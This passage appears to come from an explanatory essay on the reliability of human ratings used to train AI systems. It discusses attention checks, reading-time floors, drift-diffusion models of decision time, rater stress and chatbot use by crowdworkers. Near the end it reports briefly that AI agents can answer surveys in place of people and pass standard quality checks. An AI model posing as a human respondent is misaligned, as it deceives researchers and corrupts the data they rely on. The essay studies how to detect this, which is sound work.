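People who hold any of the four views can accept that a company should discard labels from raters who didn't read the answers, so inattention looks like the easiest fault to condemn without relying on a moral standard.

But a company can't see inattention directly. It sees a wrong answer to a check, and attentive people sometimes give wrong answers too.

### Following an instruction and agreeing with the designer

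An instructed item requires almost no agreement between the rater and the person who wrote it. If the text tells her to choose "Mild" and she chooses "None", she either missed the instruction or ignored it. The exception is when designers put the instruction inside one of the AI system's answers, as in Mara's batch. A careful rater may then think the system wrote it and mark the answer down for giving her a strange order.

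People answering in good faith can more easily fail answer-key items. Curran and Hauser (2019), in *I’m paid biweekly, just not by leprechauns*, had people think aloud while answering items of this kind. One was "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns", which a thoughtful person should presumably reject. They found that people occasionally had a valid reason for the "wrong" answer, more often on some items than on others. A person might agree with the leprechaun item because she really is paid every two weeks. Rosenzweig, Edelman and Moss, writing for the recruitment company CloudResearch, mention people who endorsed a statement about "parabanjology", an invented subject, because it sounded interesting.

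Designers also misjudge how a careful person will answer. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, included the statements "I am ffhjhl" and "I am sqnmmp" in a survey and expected careful people's answers to them to be unrelated. The answers were almost perfectly correlated, because someone who can't understand either statement gives both the same answer.

A designer who hears the explanation about leprechauns will probably accept it. He may be less willing to accept an unexpected moral reason, which can look to him like bad values or an excuse.

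### Three checks in thirty posts

*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) used both kinds of check. The researchers wanted to know whether people recognise distress differently in posts from their own community, so they asked 321 people to label posts from six Reddit forums, including ones for veterans and mothers. The distress labels were "None", "Mild" and "Moderate+". Each batch of 30 posts came with three instructed items, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two.

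If a rater fails each instructed item with probability $q$, and failing one makes her no more likely to fail another, the chance that this rule excludes her is

$$P(\text{excluded}) = 3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

The rule has a 0.7% chance of excluding a careful rater who lapses on 5% of items. Someone who picks at random among five options fails each check 80% of the time, and the rule excludes about 90% of such people. It catches fewer of them when there are fewer options, because a random pick is then more likely to be right.

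| Rater | Fails each item | Excluded after one failure | Excluded after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with occasional lapses | 5% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Picks at random among five options | 80% | 99% | 90% |
| Picks at random among three options | 67% | 96% | 74% |
| Picks at random between two options | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| Reads half the items, picks at random among three options on the rest | 33% | 70% | 26% |

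With the three distress labels, about a quarter of random clickers would avoid exclusion. If a company applied the same rule to choices between two answers, half would. The company could instead use ten instructed items and exclude raters after three failures, which would remove about 95% of random clickers and about 1% of careful raters.

Excluding people after a single failed check can remove more good raters than bad ones. In a pool of 1,000 raters answering checks with three options, where 100 click at random and 900 are careful, a one-failure rule removes 96 random clickers and 128 careful raters. The two-failure rule removes 74 random clickers and only about seven careful raters. So when most of the pool is careful, one failed check is weak evidence against a rater, but two are strong evidence.

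These figures hold only if lapses are independent of one another, which is doubtful because attention tends to come and go in stretches. A rater might read everything on nineteen evenings and nothing on the twentieth, when she is ill. If she misses every instruction that evening, she still fails 5% of items overall, but the rule excludes 5% of her batches instead of 0.7%. Excluding that batch is justified, since she didn't read it, but it doesn't mean her other nineteen batches are worthless.

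The researchers' answer-key test keeps out many more random clickers. Before the main task, each participant labelled ten practice posts, and anyone who disagreed with the reference labels on more than three posts could not continue. If only the three distress labels counted, a random clicker would pass about 2% of the time. But the test also excludes attentive people who see distress differently. A participant who has a 90% chance of agreeing with the researchers on each post will fail about 1% of the time, while one who has a 70% chance will fail 35% of the time.

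That second participant may be the person the researchers were looking for. The first author and two computer science undergraduates set the reference labels, choosing posts on which all three felt highly confident. Their written guide assigns "None" to any post whose author doesn't express a negative feeling in the first person. One veteran in the study explained that veterans hide their feelings and that others must read between the lines. Participants who did this on the practice posts could have failed the entry test for using the knowledge the researchers wanted to study. Easy practice posts make this less likely, but we can't tell from the published results how often it happened. Raters from the community were only modestly more likely than outsiders to agree with the community's overall label (an odds ratio of 1.18), and the entry test may have made that difference smaller.

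### Correcting for the raters who get through

Suppose attentive raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but a fifth of the raters click at random and pass the checks. The company will see a preference of 74%, because $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.74$. If the company knows the share of random clickers, $f$, it can recover the attentive raters' preference, $p$, from the observed share:

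$$p = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - f/2}{1-f} = \frac{0.74 - 0.10}{0.80} = 0.80$$

The company can do this without deciding whether A is the better answer. It needs only an estimate of $f$, which it can get from the instructed items. When there are two options, random clickers miss half the instructions, so if raters miss 10% of them overall, about 20% of the raters are clicking at random (or slightly fewer, since careful people sometimes miss one too). The estimate needn't be perfect. An estimate of 10% would give a preference of 77%, and an estimate of 30% would give 84%.

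If the same fifth of raters instead always click the first option, A gets 84% of the votes when it comes first and 64% when it comes second. For a closer pair, the habit can change the winner. A true preference of 55% for A becomes 64% when A comes first and 44% when it comes second. Showing each order equally often turns this habit into random error, and the 20-point gap between the two orders estimates the share of raters who always click first. The estimate will be too high if attentive raters also lean slightly towards whatever they read first.

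Randomising the order doesn't help when raters score one answer at a time. According to Kay, careless people often repeat one response or cycle through a few neighbouring ones to avoid detection. On a scale of harm, someone who always clicks "harmless" makes every item look safer. The company would then have to estimate which responses careless raters favour, perhaps from the wrong options they choose on instructed items, and subtract those instead of an even split.

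Like reweighting, this kind of correction can't recover what the inattentive raters would have thought if they had read the answers. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* treats a check as an attempt to identify people whose responses contain no measurement error, and sets out the assumptions under which simply excluding everyone else is valid.

### Fourteen people out of 529

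In 2022 a doctoral student's experience started a dispute among psychologists about what failed checks mean. Webb and Tangney (2022) describe how Webb, the student, recruited 529 participants on Mechanical Turk for a 45- to 50-minute survey on suicidal thoughts and concluded that at most 14 were humans who had given valid data. They offered this as a warning based on one person's experience, and the article was not peer-reviewed.

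Only 140 of the 529 people finished the survey. The screening removed 193 for their age or language and 136 for twice failing a quiz on the consent form, and another 60 didn't finish. Of the 140, 16 failed at least one of the three instructed items, and 13 of those failed exactly one. If all 140 were careful but lapsed on 5% of such items, about 19 would fail exactly one, so the single failures give no reason to think anything was wrong.

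The case for bad data depends on the later checks. Of the 124 people who passed all three instructed items, 110 failed one of these checks. Forty-seven had finished in under twenty minutes. The other 63 gave odd descriptions of themselves, such as nonsense phrases or the same list of phrases in the same order as other participants. Either the instructed items let through many careless people or the later checks were unfair.

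Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, mostly blame the study. They point out that people who were ineligible or failed the consent quiz never took part, so they shouldn't be counted in the sample. In laboratory studies, 14 to 18% of participants fail attention checks when motivated or monitored, and up to 28% fail when unmotivated. These rates are only roughly comparable with Webb and Tangney's, because a laboratory check that hides its instruction in a longer text is harder than their one-line items. Even attentive people occasionally fail an item, so Cuskley and Sulik exclude only participants who fail more than one.

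Cuskley and Sulik also argue that Webb and Tangney's survey gave people reasons to stop caring. By their estimate, it paid about $6 for up to fifty minutes, whereas online surveys should ideally last five to fifteen minutes. Towards the end of long questionnaires, people speed up, give shorter answers and become more careless. The survey also required at least twenty sentences of self-description, and Cuskley and Sulik suspect that some odd replies were "the last gasp of thoroughly bored participants".

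This is a good argument about whom to blame, but careless answers are no more informative when boredom causes them. Cuskley and Sulik are also too quick to excuse the matching replies. As they say, many people in their early twenties expect to marry and buy a car, but that doesn't explain why several people listed the same plans in the same order.

How a company can fix inattention depends on its cause. If raters fail checks because the job is long and badly paid, their replacements will soon be just as bored. Kung et al. (2018) cite estimates of careless answering that range from 5% to as high as 60% when people have little or no incentive. A company that blames its raters' characters may spend years screening raters when shorter batches and better pay could have fixed the problem.

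### Who the problem respondents were

Webb and Tangney blamed "bots" in their title, meaning programs that fill in surveys automatically. In *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026) traced most of the problem to people outside the United States who fraudulently joined U.S. studies. Their four studies covered five years and several recruitment platforms.

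The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a study in which researchers showed suspicious respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. 96% gave the Indian names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. These respondents said yes more often than no, which helps people qualify for paid surveys. They also guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, as people usually do. The researchers then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and found people who spoke little or no English.

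One of the researchers, Leib Litman, co-founded CloudResearch, which sells protection against such respondents. But another team also found no "bot epidemic" in three Mechanical Turk surveys run between 2018 and 2020, although 25 to 35% of their data was of dubious quality (Ahler, Roush and Sood, 2021, *The micro-task market for lemons*). These studies are weaker evidence about current raters, since AI agents can now pass attention checks.

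Someone who says yes to everything will pass an instructed item if the required answer is "Yes", as it was for one of Webb and Tangney's three items. An instruction to select an unusual answer would have caught anyone doing this.

Honest raters can also fail attention checks because their English is poor. *Perception of an ambiguous figure is affected by own-age social biases* recruited 418 people in the United States and 225 in India for a study of a visual illusion. Only 6% of the Americans failed the attention checks, but 55% of the Indians did. The researchers thought many of the Indians might not have understood the instructions, and they dropped the whole Indian sample, including everyone who had passed. A company could reasonably discard a label from someone who couldn't follow the text. But if it wanted moral views from both countries, it should translate the task, because screening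 would leave mostly American opinions.

### Whether passing predicts careful judgment

A company that uses attention checks hopes that people who pass them also read and weigh the ordinary items. Kay's study comes closest to testing this, although it used statements about personality and habits instead of moral questions. Participants rated 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should mostly disagree with the other, so answers to the two should correlate negatively.

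On Prolific and on CloudResearch's own platform, Connect, most of the pairs correlated negatively. Among 400 people on Mechanical Turk, 26 of the 27 pairs correlated positively. Kay then removed everyone who had answered faster than two seconds per item, given the same response to over half the items in a row, or failed at least two of four instructed items. This removed 47% of the sample, but 18 of the 27 pairs still correlated positively. In a second sample of 600 people with long records and approval rates above 95%, the same screen removed 61%, and seven pairs still correlated positively.

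So people can pass the usual checks and still answer as if they hadn't read the questions. How often this happens depends on the pool. If half the raters click at random among three options, and a company removes anyone who fails at least two of three check items, about 21% of the remaining raters are random clickers. If only a tenth click at random, the figure is about 3%. A company can therefore be much less sure of a Mechanical Turk rater who passes than of a Prolific rater who does.

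People also seem to take more care over some items in a survey than others. The exception among the 27 pairs was "I consider myself a Democrat" and "I consider myself a Republican", which had almost no correlation in the first sample and a negative one in the second after screening. Kay suspects that the capital letters drew people's attention, or that participants expected these answers to qualify them for later studies. A rater may skim a dull instructed item but read a question about abortion closely. Raters who have learned to look for instructions may read little besides them.

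None of this shows whether people who pass attention checks judge contested moral questions more carefully. To find out, researchers could give several hundred raters the same twenty contested comparisons twice, a few weeks apart, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Each session would also include twenty easy comparisons and ten instructed items, and the researchers would keep the data from raters who failed. After some of the contested pairs, they would ask a factual question about a detail near the end of an answer, such as what the friend in Mara's thirty-first pair had already told her manager.

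If raters who fail more instructed items also miss more of these details and contradict themselves more often on the contested pairs, the checks are a useful guide to how carefully people judge contested pairs. If those raters contradict themselves more often only on the easy pairs, the checks predict little about contested judgments. If raters who pass every check and remember the details still often reverse their contested choices, stricter checks won't make those labels reliable.

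## Whether hurried judgments are worse judgments

A company can also time its raters, which requires no planted questions and doesn't penalize unusual opinions. If Mara takes nine seconds to choose between two answers totalling six hundred words, she can't have read them. But if she spends two minutes on another pair, she may be rushing because her employer allows only two minutes, or she may have found the choice easy. The company can reject only the nine-second label based on time alone.

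### The time it takes to read two answers

Suppose a careful reader manages 250 words a minute. Two answers of 300 words each then take

$$t_{\text{floor}} = \frac{600 \text{ words}}{250 \text{ words per minute}} = 2.4 \text{ minutes} = 144 \text{ seconds}$$

A company should assume a fast reading speed, because a floor based on a typical reader would reject fast readers who had read every word. At 400 words a minute the floor is 90 seconds, and at 600 it is a minute. Mara would have needed to read 4,000 words a minute. Rettig and Blom's limit of 0.3 seconds per word, which removed many fast readers, equals only 200 words a minute.

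A company needs no moral standard to reject labels given faster than a lenient minimum reading time, but it does rely on the instruction to read both answers in full. A rater who sees that one answer is in the wrong language, or opens with a recipe for poison, may choose correctly after ten words. The company loses little by discarding her label, because other raters will agree with it. When it calculates the minimum time, it should also leave out any text she has already read, such as the earlier turns of a long conversation.

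Staying above the floor proves much less. Mara can open the page, make tea and click the left-hand answer four minutes later.

### Why strong preferences produce fast answers

Once a rater has had time to read, a quick decision may be a sign that she has a clear view. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person comparing two options gathers small, unreliable pieces of evidence for each. Her leaning wavers, but on average it moves towards the option she prefers, and it moves faster when she prefers it strongly. She decides when the leaning reaches a threshold. In symbols, her leaning after $t$ seconds of thought is

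$$E(t) = vt + B(t)$$

where $v$ is the strength of her preference for answer A over answer B (negative if she prefers B) and $B(t)$ is random wavering. She chooses A if $E$ reaches $a$ first and B if it reaches $-a$ first. A cautious person has a high threshold $a$. The model gives the probability that she chooses A and her average decision time:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

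When a rater has no preference, the average time is $a^2$. The left-hand formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of $2av$, so the drift-diffusion model adds a prediction about time to the formula that developers already use.

The table below assumes that a rater with no preference takes sixty seconds to decide, not counting reading.

| Score difference | Chooses the answer she prefers | Average decision time | Decides in under 20 seconds |
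|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no preference) | – | 60 seconds | 17% |
| 1 | 73% | 55 seconds | 18% |
| 2 | 88% | 46 seconds | 23% |
| 4 | 98% | 29 seconds | 40% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 20 seconds | 61% |

A company that deleted every decision made in under twenty seconds would lose 61% of its labels on the clearest pairs but only 17% of its labels from raters who had no preference. The labels it kept on any one pair would be no more accurate, because in the model, for a given threshold and strength of preference, a rater's fast choices match her preference as often as her slow ones.

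Deleting fast votes can also change whose views count. Suppose 30 of 100 raters strongly prefer answer A, by a score difference of 6, and the other 70 slightly prefer B, by a difference of 1. A gets 49% of the votes. If the company deletes votes made in under twenty seconds, A's share falls to 39%, because most of the deleted votes come from the raters who felt strongly.

Impatient raters are fast too, however. If we halve the threshold of a rater with no preference, her average time falls from sixty seconds to fifteen, which is faster than a careful rater with an overwhelming preference. One label can't distinguish the two, but repeated labels can. Shen Li, Yuyang Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use the relation

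$$\frac{v}{a} = \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}$$

where a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1. Someone who picks at random averages about zero however quickly she clicks, so her estimated preference stays near zero. Someone who picks the same answer quickly every time gets a high estimate. The company must swap the answers on the screen between repeats, or Mara's left-clicking will look like a passion for whichever answer is on the left.

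### Using response times to learn preferences

Several research teams want developers to learn from fast answers instead of deleting them. Shen Li's team took three datasets of real choices and response times, fitted a model to each participant's data, and simulated a system trying to find that participant's favourite option. The system made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. Response times helped most when preferences were strong, because when someone always picks the same option, her choices alone don't show how much she likes it.

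Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the idea to more complex reward models. They tested it on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 examples of AI-generated images, and recovered preferences more accurately with response times than without. But they simulated both the choices and the response times with a drift-diffusion model, using an existing reward model as the true preference. Their experiment shows that the method works if people behave as drift-diffusion predicts, but it did not test whether raters do.

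*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to find the average preference of a mixed group, even when each anonymous rater makes only one choice. In the example with thirty strong supporters of A and seventy mild supporters of B, B narrowly wins the vote, but the average score difference is 1.1 in favour of A. Choices alone can't reveal this average, however many raters a company hires. With response times added, the method recovered the average in simulations and also worked on data from people choosing between amounts of money available at different dates. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a related proof that choices alone cannot adapt a reward model to every new kind of rater, while choices and times together can. The proof assumes several raters of each kind with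 exactly the same preferences.

Echenique and his colleagues describe the average as a utilitarian goal, and it depends on the moral view that people who care more should count for more. Someone who believes in one vote per rater would let B win. The method also assumes everyone has the same threshold. If one group is merely impatient, its mild preferences will look strong.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test, which used real times from people rating text. The data came from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. The researchers compared each worker's times only with that worker's other times, and grouped texts by length, but the reward model trained with this information did poorly. When they instead used agreement between the four people who judged each pair as the sign of a strong preference, accuracy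 on a separate benchmark rose by 3 percentage points. In simulations, where the times did reflect preferences, the same method using times needed only 61 to 83% of the usual amount of data.

Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref's times were uninformative because workers also had to give reasons and fill in other ratings. Variation in reading time may also hide how long raters spend deciding. Someone who slows from 300 to 200 words a minute takes an extra sixty seconds to read six hundred words, as long as an undecided rater's thinking time in the table. Shen Li's team treats the time before a person starts to decide as constant, which is more plausible for choosing between two snacks than between two essays. Until someone finds a better way to separate reading from deciding, a company has little reason to delete fast answers above the floor or to give them extra weight.

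### Moral verdicts under time pressure

A deadline might change people's verdicts as well as cut their reading short. Greene argues that quick emotion makes people reject pushing the man off the footbridge, while slower reasoning favours the utilitarian verdict, which saves more lives. If he is right, hurried people should give fewer utilitarian verdicts. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* cites several earlier studies that found this.

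*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* found no clear effect of time pressure on how people judged moral dilemmas. The 543 people who were hurried gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time, and the 559 who answered after a delay did so 45.3% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Even assuming the greatest possible variation between people, the data are hard to reconcile with hurry raising the utilitarian share by more than about 9 points or lowering it by more than about 3. A smaller experiment, which gave 143 people a second mental task and left 168 without one, also found no significant effect. These results are averages, so some people may have changed their verdicts in each direction.

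Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found a larger difference, opposite to the one Greene predicted. They gave the standard trolley dilemma to 119 Japanese women undergraduates. Utilitarian verdicts fell from 52.9% when the students answered intuitively to 43.7% when they deliberated and 37.0% after group discussion. The percentages match 63, 52 and 44 students out of 119, so the same students seem to have answered all three times. If they answered in that order, both repetition and the extra time may have contributed to the change.

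The majority switched sides in that experiment, but a group's majority can switch without anyone changing her preference. In the mixed group of a hundred raters, A got 49% of the votes. If a deadline makes everyone halve her threshold, A gets 55%, because raters with a mild preference for B now choose almost at random, while those with a strong preference for A choose it almost as often as before.

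Hurried people may also fall back on a default answer. In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a shorter time limit had more effect on dilemmas that should need more deliberation. But people decided faster when a moral rule conflicted with the best outcome, which doesn't fit Greene's account well. The researchers pointed out that in most such dilemmas "no" means both doing nothing and obeying the rule, so people under pressure might say "no" when unsure. If a rating screen has a button that feels safe, such as "harmful", a deadline could make the labels stricter without changing any rater's standards.

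Comparing dilemmas that people answer quickly with ones they answer slowly can't show how time affects their judgments. *Pulling the lever in a hurry* reports that trolley-like dilemmas drew more utilitarian choices and slower answers than other dilemmas, and concludes that weighing costs and benefits takes time. That may be so, but the drift-diffusion model predicts slow answers whenever people are torn, whichever way they decide.

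### When the slower verdict is better

Suppose a company finds that raters give different verdicts under a two-minute limit than under a ten-minute one. The limit has no bearing on what is right, so at least some of the verdicts must be wrong, but the company can't tell which ones from the difference alone. As Berker argued about brain scans, we need a further premise to infer which judgment is correct from what influenced it.

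Some arguments for the slower verdict use a moral premise. Someone who prefers it because it saves more lives assumes that saving more lives is what matters. If the students in Hashimoto's experiment are typical, this person should prefer the fast verdict.

Other arguments need only facts about the case. Suppose hurried raters side against Mara's friend, and raters with more time side with her. If the difference comes mainly from hurried raters who missed a sentence saying that her manager had agreed to the arrangement, those raters were judging a different case from the one they were given. The company can check this by asking raters about the sentence after each choice. If the hurried raters remember it as well as the slower ones, this argument fails.

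More time may also help a rater express her own view, even if that view is terrible. In the drift-diffusion model, a person with a mild preference chooses in line with it 73% of the time and takes 55 seconds. If she doubles her threshold, she does so 88% of the time but takes about three minutes. If she halves it, she takes only 15 seconds but chooses in line with her preference 62% of the time. This seems a good reason to relax deadlines, provided the model is roughly right about moral choices, which the trolley experiments don't establish.

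Finally, the company could show the rater both of her verdicts a month later, without saying which one she gave in a hurry, and ask which she stands by. If raters usually choose the slower verdict, the company can prefer slower verdicts without deciding what is right. The raters' choices have some authority because they are judging by their own standards.

A rater's later opinion may not be better than her earlier one, because she may have used the extra time to talk herself out of something she had seen clearly. Someone who recoils at a cruel joke may reflect further, think of five reasons why it is harmless, and sincerely endorse that conclusion. Trusting the later opinion assumes that reflection usually improves moral judgment, and Kelly and McGrath's example of a man who believes in random killing shows that it need not. Still, this assumption is much weaker than a view about which verdict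 is right, and people who disagree about the verdict can share it.

### How much time raters get

Raters often don't choose how fast they work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and its partner TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. Some had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of everyone surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad, and unhappy workers may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the percentages may not hold for all raters.

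Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes similar pressure. It relays a Bloomberg report that people checking answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes. Someone reading six hundred words in that time would have 36 seconds left to think at 250 words a minute, and none at 200. One of the Bard tasks also came with sample sentences and their sources.

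In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelance communications expert called Victoria (not her real name) describes contract work for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task, and workers who ran over were not paid for the task. This is one person's account, but the incentive she describes is harsher than a fixed sum per task, which still pays slow raters something.

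Raters with insecure jobs also have a harder time ignoring a time limit. The Nation (2025) reports that GlobalLogic, which employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google, laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025. A client can put raters under pressure without employing them. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes research by the Dutch non-profit SOMO that found at least 30 data-work platforms serving five large technology companies, whose cost cuts and tight deadlines can affect workers' conditions.

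None of these sources measured whether the pressure made labels worse, but they give reason to be careful about blaming the rater for haste. If an employer's time limit is shorter than the time needed to read the text, the rater must skip some of it or lose her pay. As with bored raters, replacing hasty ones won't help if the conditions stay the same. The company may also select people who read English quickly, which has little to do with moral judgment.

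### Whether strain pushes labels in one direction

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained stress, especially those who read distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. Raters in the same conditions would then shift in the same direction, and if the shift is a mistake, they would share the error. Collecting more labels could make up for much of any random error caused by deadlines and fatigue, but not for an error the raters share.

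This hypothesis is untested. Its proponents say they have no direct evidence of such a change in RLHF raters, and that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not preference ranking. They suggest that workers might carry the strain over from moderation jobs or develop it while comparing answers to users who write about abuse or suicide.

To describe the effect, they let the score of an answer depend on the rater's state $s$, such as rested or distressed. The reward model then learns from an average over the states raters were in when they answered:

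$$\bar{p}(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the answers, and $S$ is the distribution of states in the data. In the simplest case, a fraction $f$ of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$. If the probability without strain is $p_0$, the company sees

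$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

With invented values of $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, a score difference of 0.12. At the optimisation strength used earlier ($\beta = 10$), a system that started out equally likely to give either answer would give the comforting one about 77% of the time.

Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. It would add less information than the company might think, because people who share an employer and a workload may give similar answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. That correlation is also illustrative, since nobody has measured it among RLHF raters.

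The researchers propose a pilot study that would look for the comforting style in the output of publicly available models. They acknowledge that it couldn't show that strained raters caused the style, because companies may have chosen a warm tone on purpose, or the models may have picked it up from other training data. A company with its own raters could test the cause by giving them all the same batch of distressing material and the same set of ordinary comparisons, and randomly deciding for each rater which comes first. If those who saw the distressing material first chose comforting answers more often, the company would know that recent exposure shifts labels, and by how much. Detecting the effects of months of such work would take a longer study.

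Even a clear result wouldn't show that the rested raters were right. A distressed rater may overvalue comfort, or she may understand better than a rested one what a distressed user needs. The formula averages over raters' states, so it can't show which state a company should prefer. The company could ask raters to review their labels after a week off, or ask users in distress which answers helped them, but it would still have to decide whether to rely on the rested rater's judgment or the user's.

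## Whose judgment a chatbot-assisted rating records

A rater short of time can have a chatbot read the answers for her, as Mara did on her twenty-third pair. The explanation she submitted was the best she gave all evening, but the company learns nothing from it about what she thinks.

Raters can also rely on chatbots less than that, or more. Mara might choose an answer herself and ask the chatbot only to tidy the English in her explanation. She might read both answers and ask the chatbot which it prefers before deciding. Or she might have an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser on its own, rate all forty pairs while she sleeps. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) places partial help and full delegation on a continuum with no clear cutoffs.

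The preference label is still Mara's if the chatbot only polishes her wording, but it is the chatbot's if she pastes its verdict or leaves the work to an agent. If the chatbot gives her advice, the label is harder to classify, because she may weigh the advice or simply follow it. Most studies of how often people use chatbots at work don't separate these uses, and nearly all of them cover surveys and writing tasks rather than preference labels.

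### Summaries written in 2023

About six months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study, then ran it on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It flagged 46% of them at an ordinary threshold and 33% at a stricter one. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

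A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and four co-authors repeated the task on Prolific and estimated that about a third of 161 workers had used a chatbot (*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, 2025). In a second experiment, with 720 workers, the estimate was 27.6% when the researchers did nothing to discourage chatbot use. It fell to 15.9% when they asked workers directly not to use chatbots and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Disabling copy and paste also reduced use, but asking workers to use their own words made little difference.

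Workers don't reliably admit to using chatbots. In the second experiment, 31 people showed clear signs of chatbot use, such as impossibly fast completion or stray text from ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them said they had used one. Self-reports are therefore probably low estimates. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that a third of online survey takers say they have used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. *AI in Surveys*, a summary of what appears to be the same research, adds that fewer than 10% did so often and that the most common reason was help expressing their thoughts. People may therefore use chatbots to polish their own answers more often than to supply a verdict, though polishing is also easier to admit.

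### Why recent estimates disagree

In a pilot for one of their studies, Rilla's team found that 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers plainly came from a chatbot, but copying and pasting doesn't prove that the rest did. Someone might draft an answer in another program, or copy the question into a translator. In the 2023 Mechanical Turk study, workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, and the strict classifier flagged only 15 of those. Workers often pasted passages from the original abstract.

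For their main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked copying and pasting and added several checks for bots. Only 4.7% of participants then tried to copy or paste. Chatbot use may have fallen much less than these attempts did, since a participant can photograph the screen and retype the chatbot's reply.

Keystrokes are better evidence of chatbot use. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes three studies run on Prolific between May and July 2025, with 928 participants. The researchers compared the keys each participant pressed with the text they submitted. Despite measures to deter cheating, about 9% submitted answers that seemed to come from AI or another outside source. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations but answered the questionnaires less consistently. A company that judged its raters by their written explanations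 would have ranked these participants among its best.

Studies of AI agents report a wider range of figures. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11 to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform, and even the flagged responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of AI agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave AI-detection tests to respondents on seven platforms, and between 6% and 41% failed. The Association for Psychological Science reports failure rates of 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk.

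Mistakes by the tests explain part of the difference. When Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tested people in person, 2.4% of them failed. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly fail 2.4% of humans, the share of agents on Prolific is

$$\frac{0.06 - 0.024}{1 - 0.024} = 0.037$$

or 3.7%. The true figure could be lower still, because people answering at home are probably more careless than people answering in front of a researcher. For Mechanical Turk, the same correction gives about 38%, so false alarms at that rate can't explain the result there.

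The two teams may also have caught different behaviour. Gordon's main check looks for signs of an agent in the software environment, so it should miss someone who reads the questions herself and pastes them into a chatbot. A test based on the answers might catch her. Gordon's team treats people who use chatbots to improve their answers as a separate group, and reports evidence of them in line with earlier research. The team's figure of 1% or less leaves out people like Mara, and it comes from respondents with high approval ratings.

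Prolific has a financial interest in these numbers, since it sells access to human participants. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded Gordon's study and built the detection tool. Two of the authors, including Gordon, work there, and a third used to advise the firm. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, has since cited the study in an open letter arguing that the threat is more hypothetical than real. In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. Only five AI systems produced those 125 surveys, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the tool detects agents that work differently. The poor result for Mechanical Turk, a competitor, is easier to believe because Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also found a very high failure rate there.

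### The argument over AI agents

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could answer survey questions much as a person would and pass the standard quality checks.

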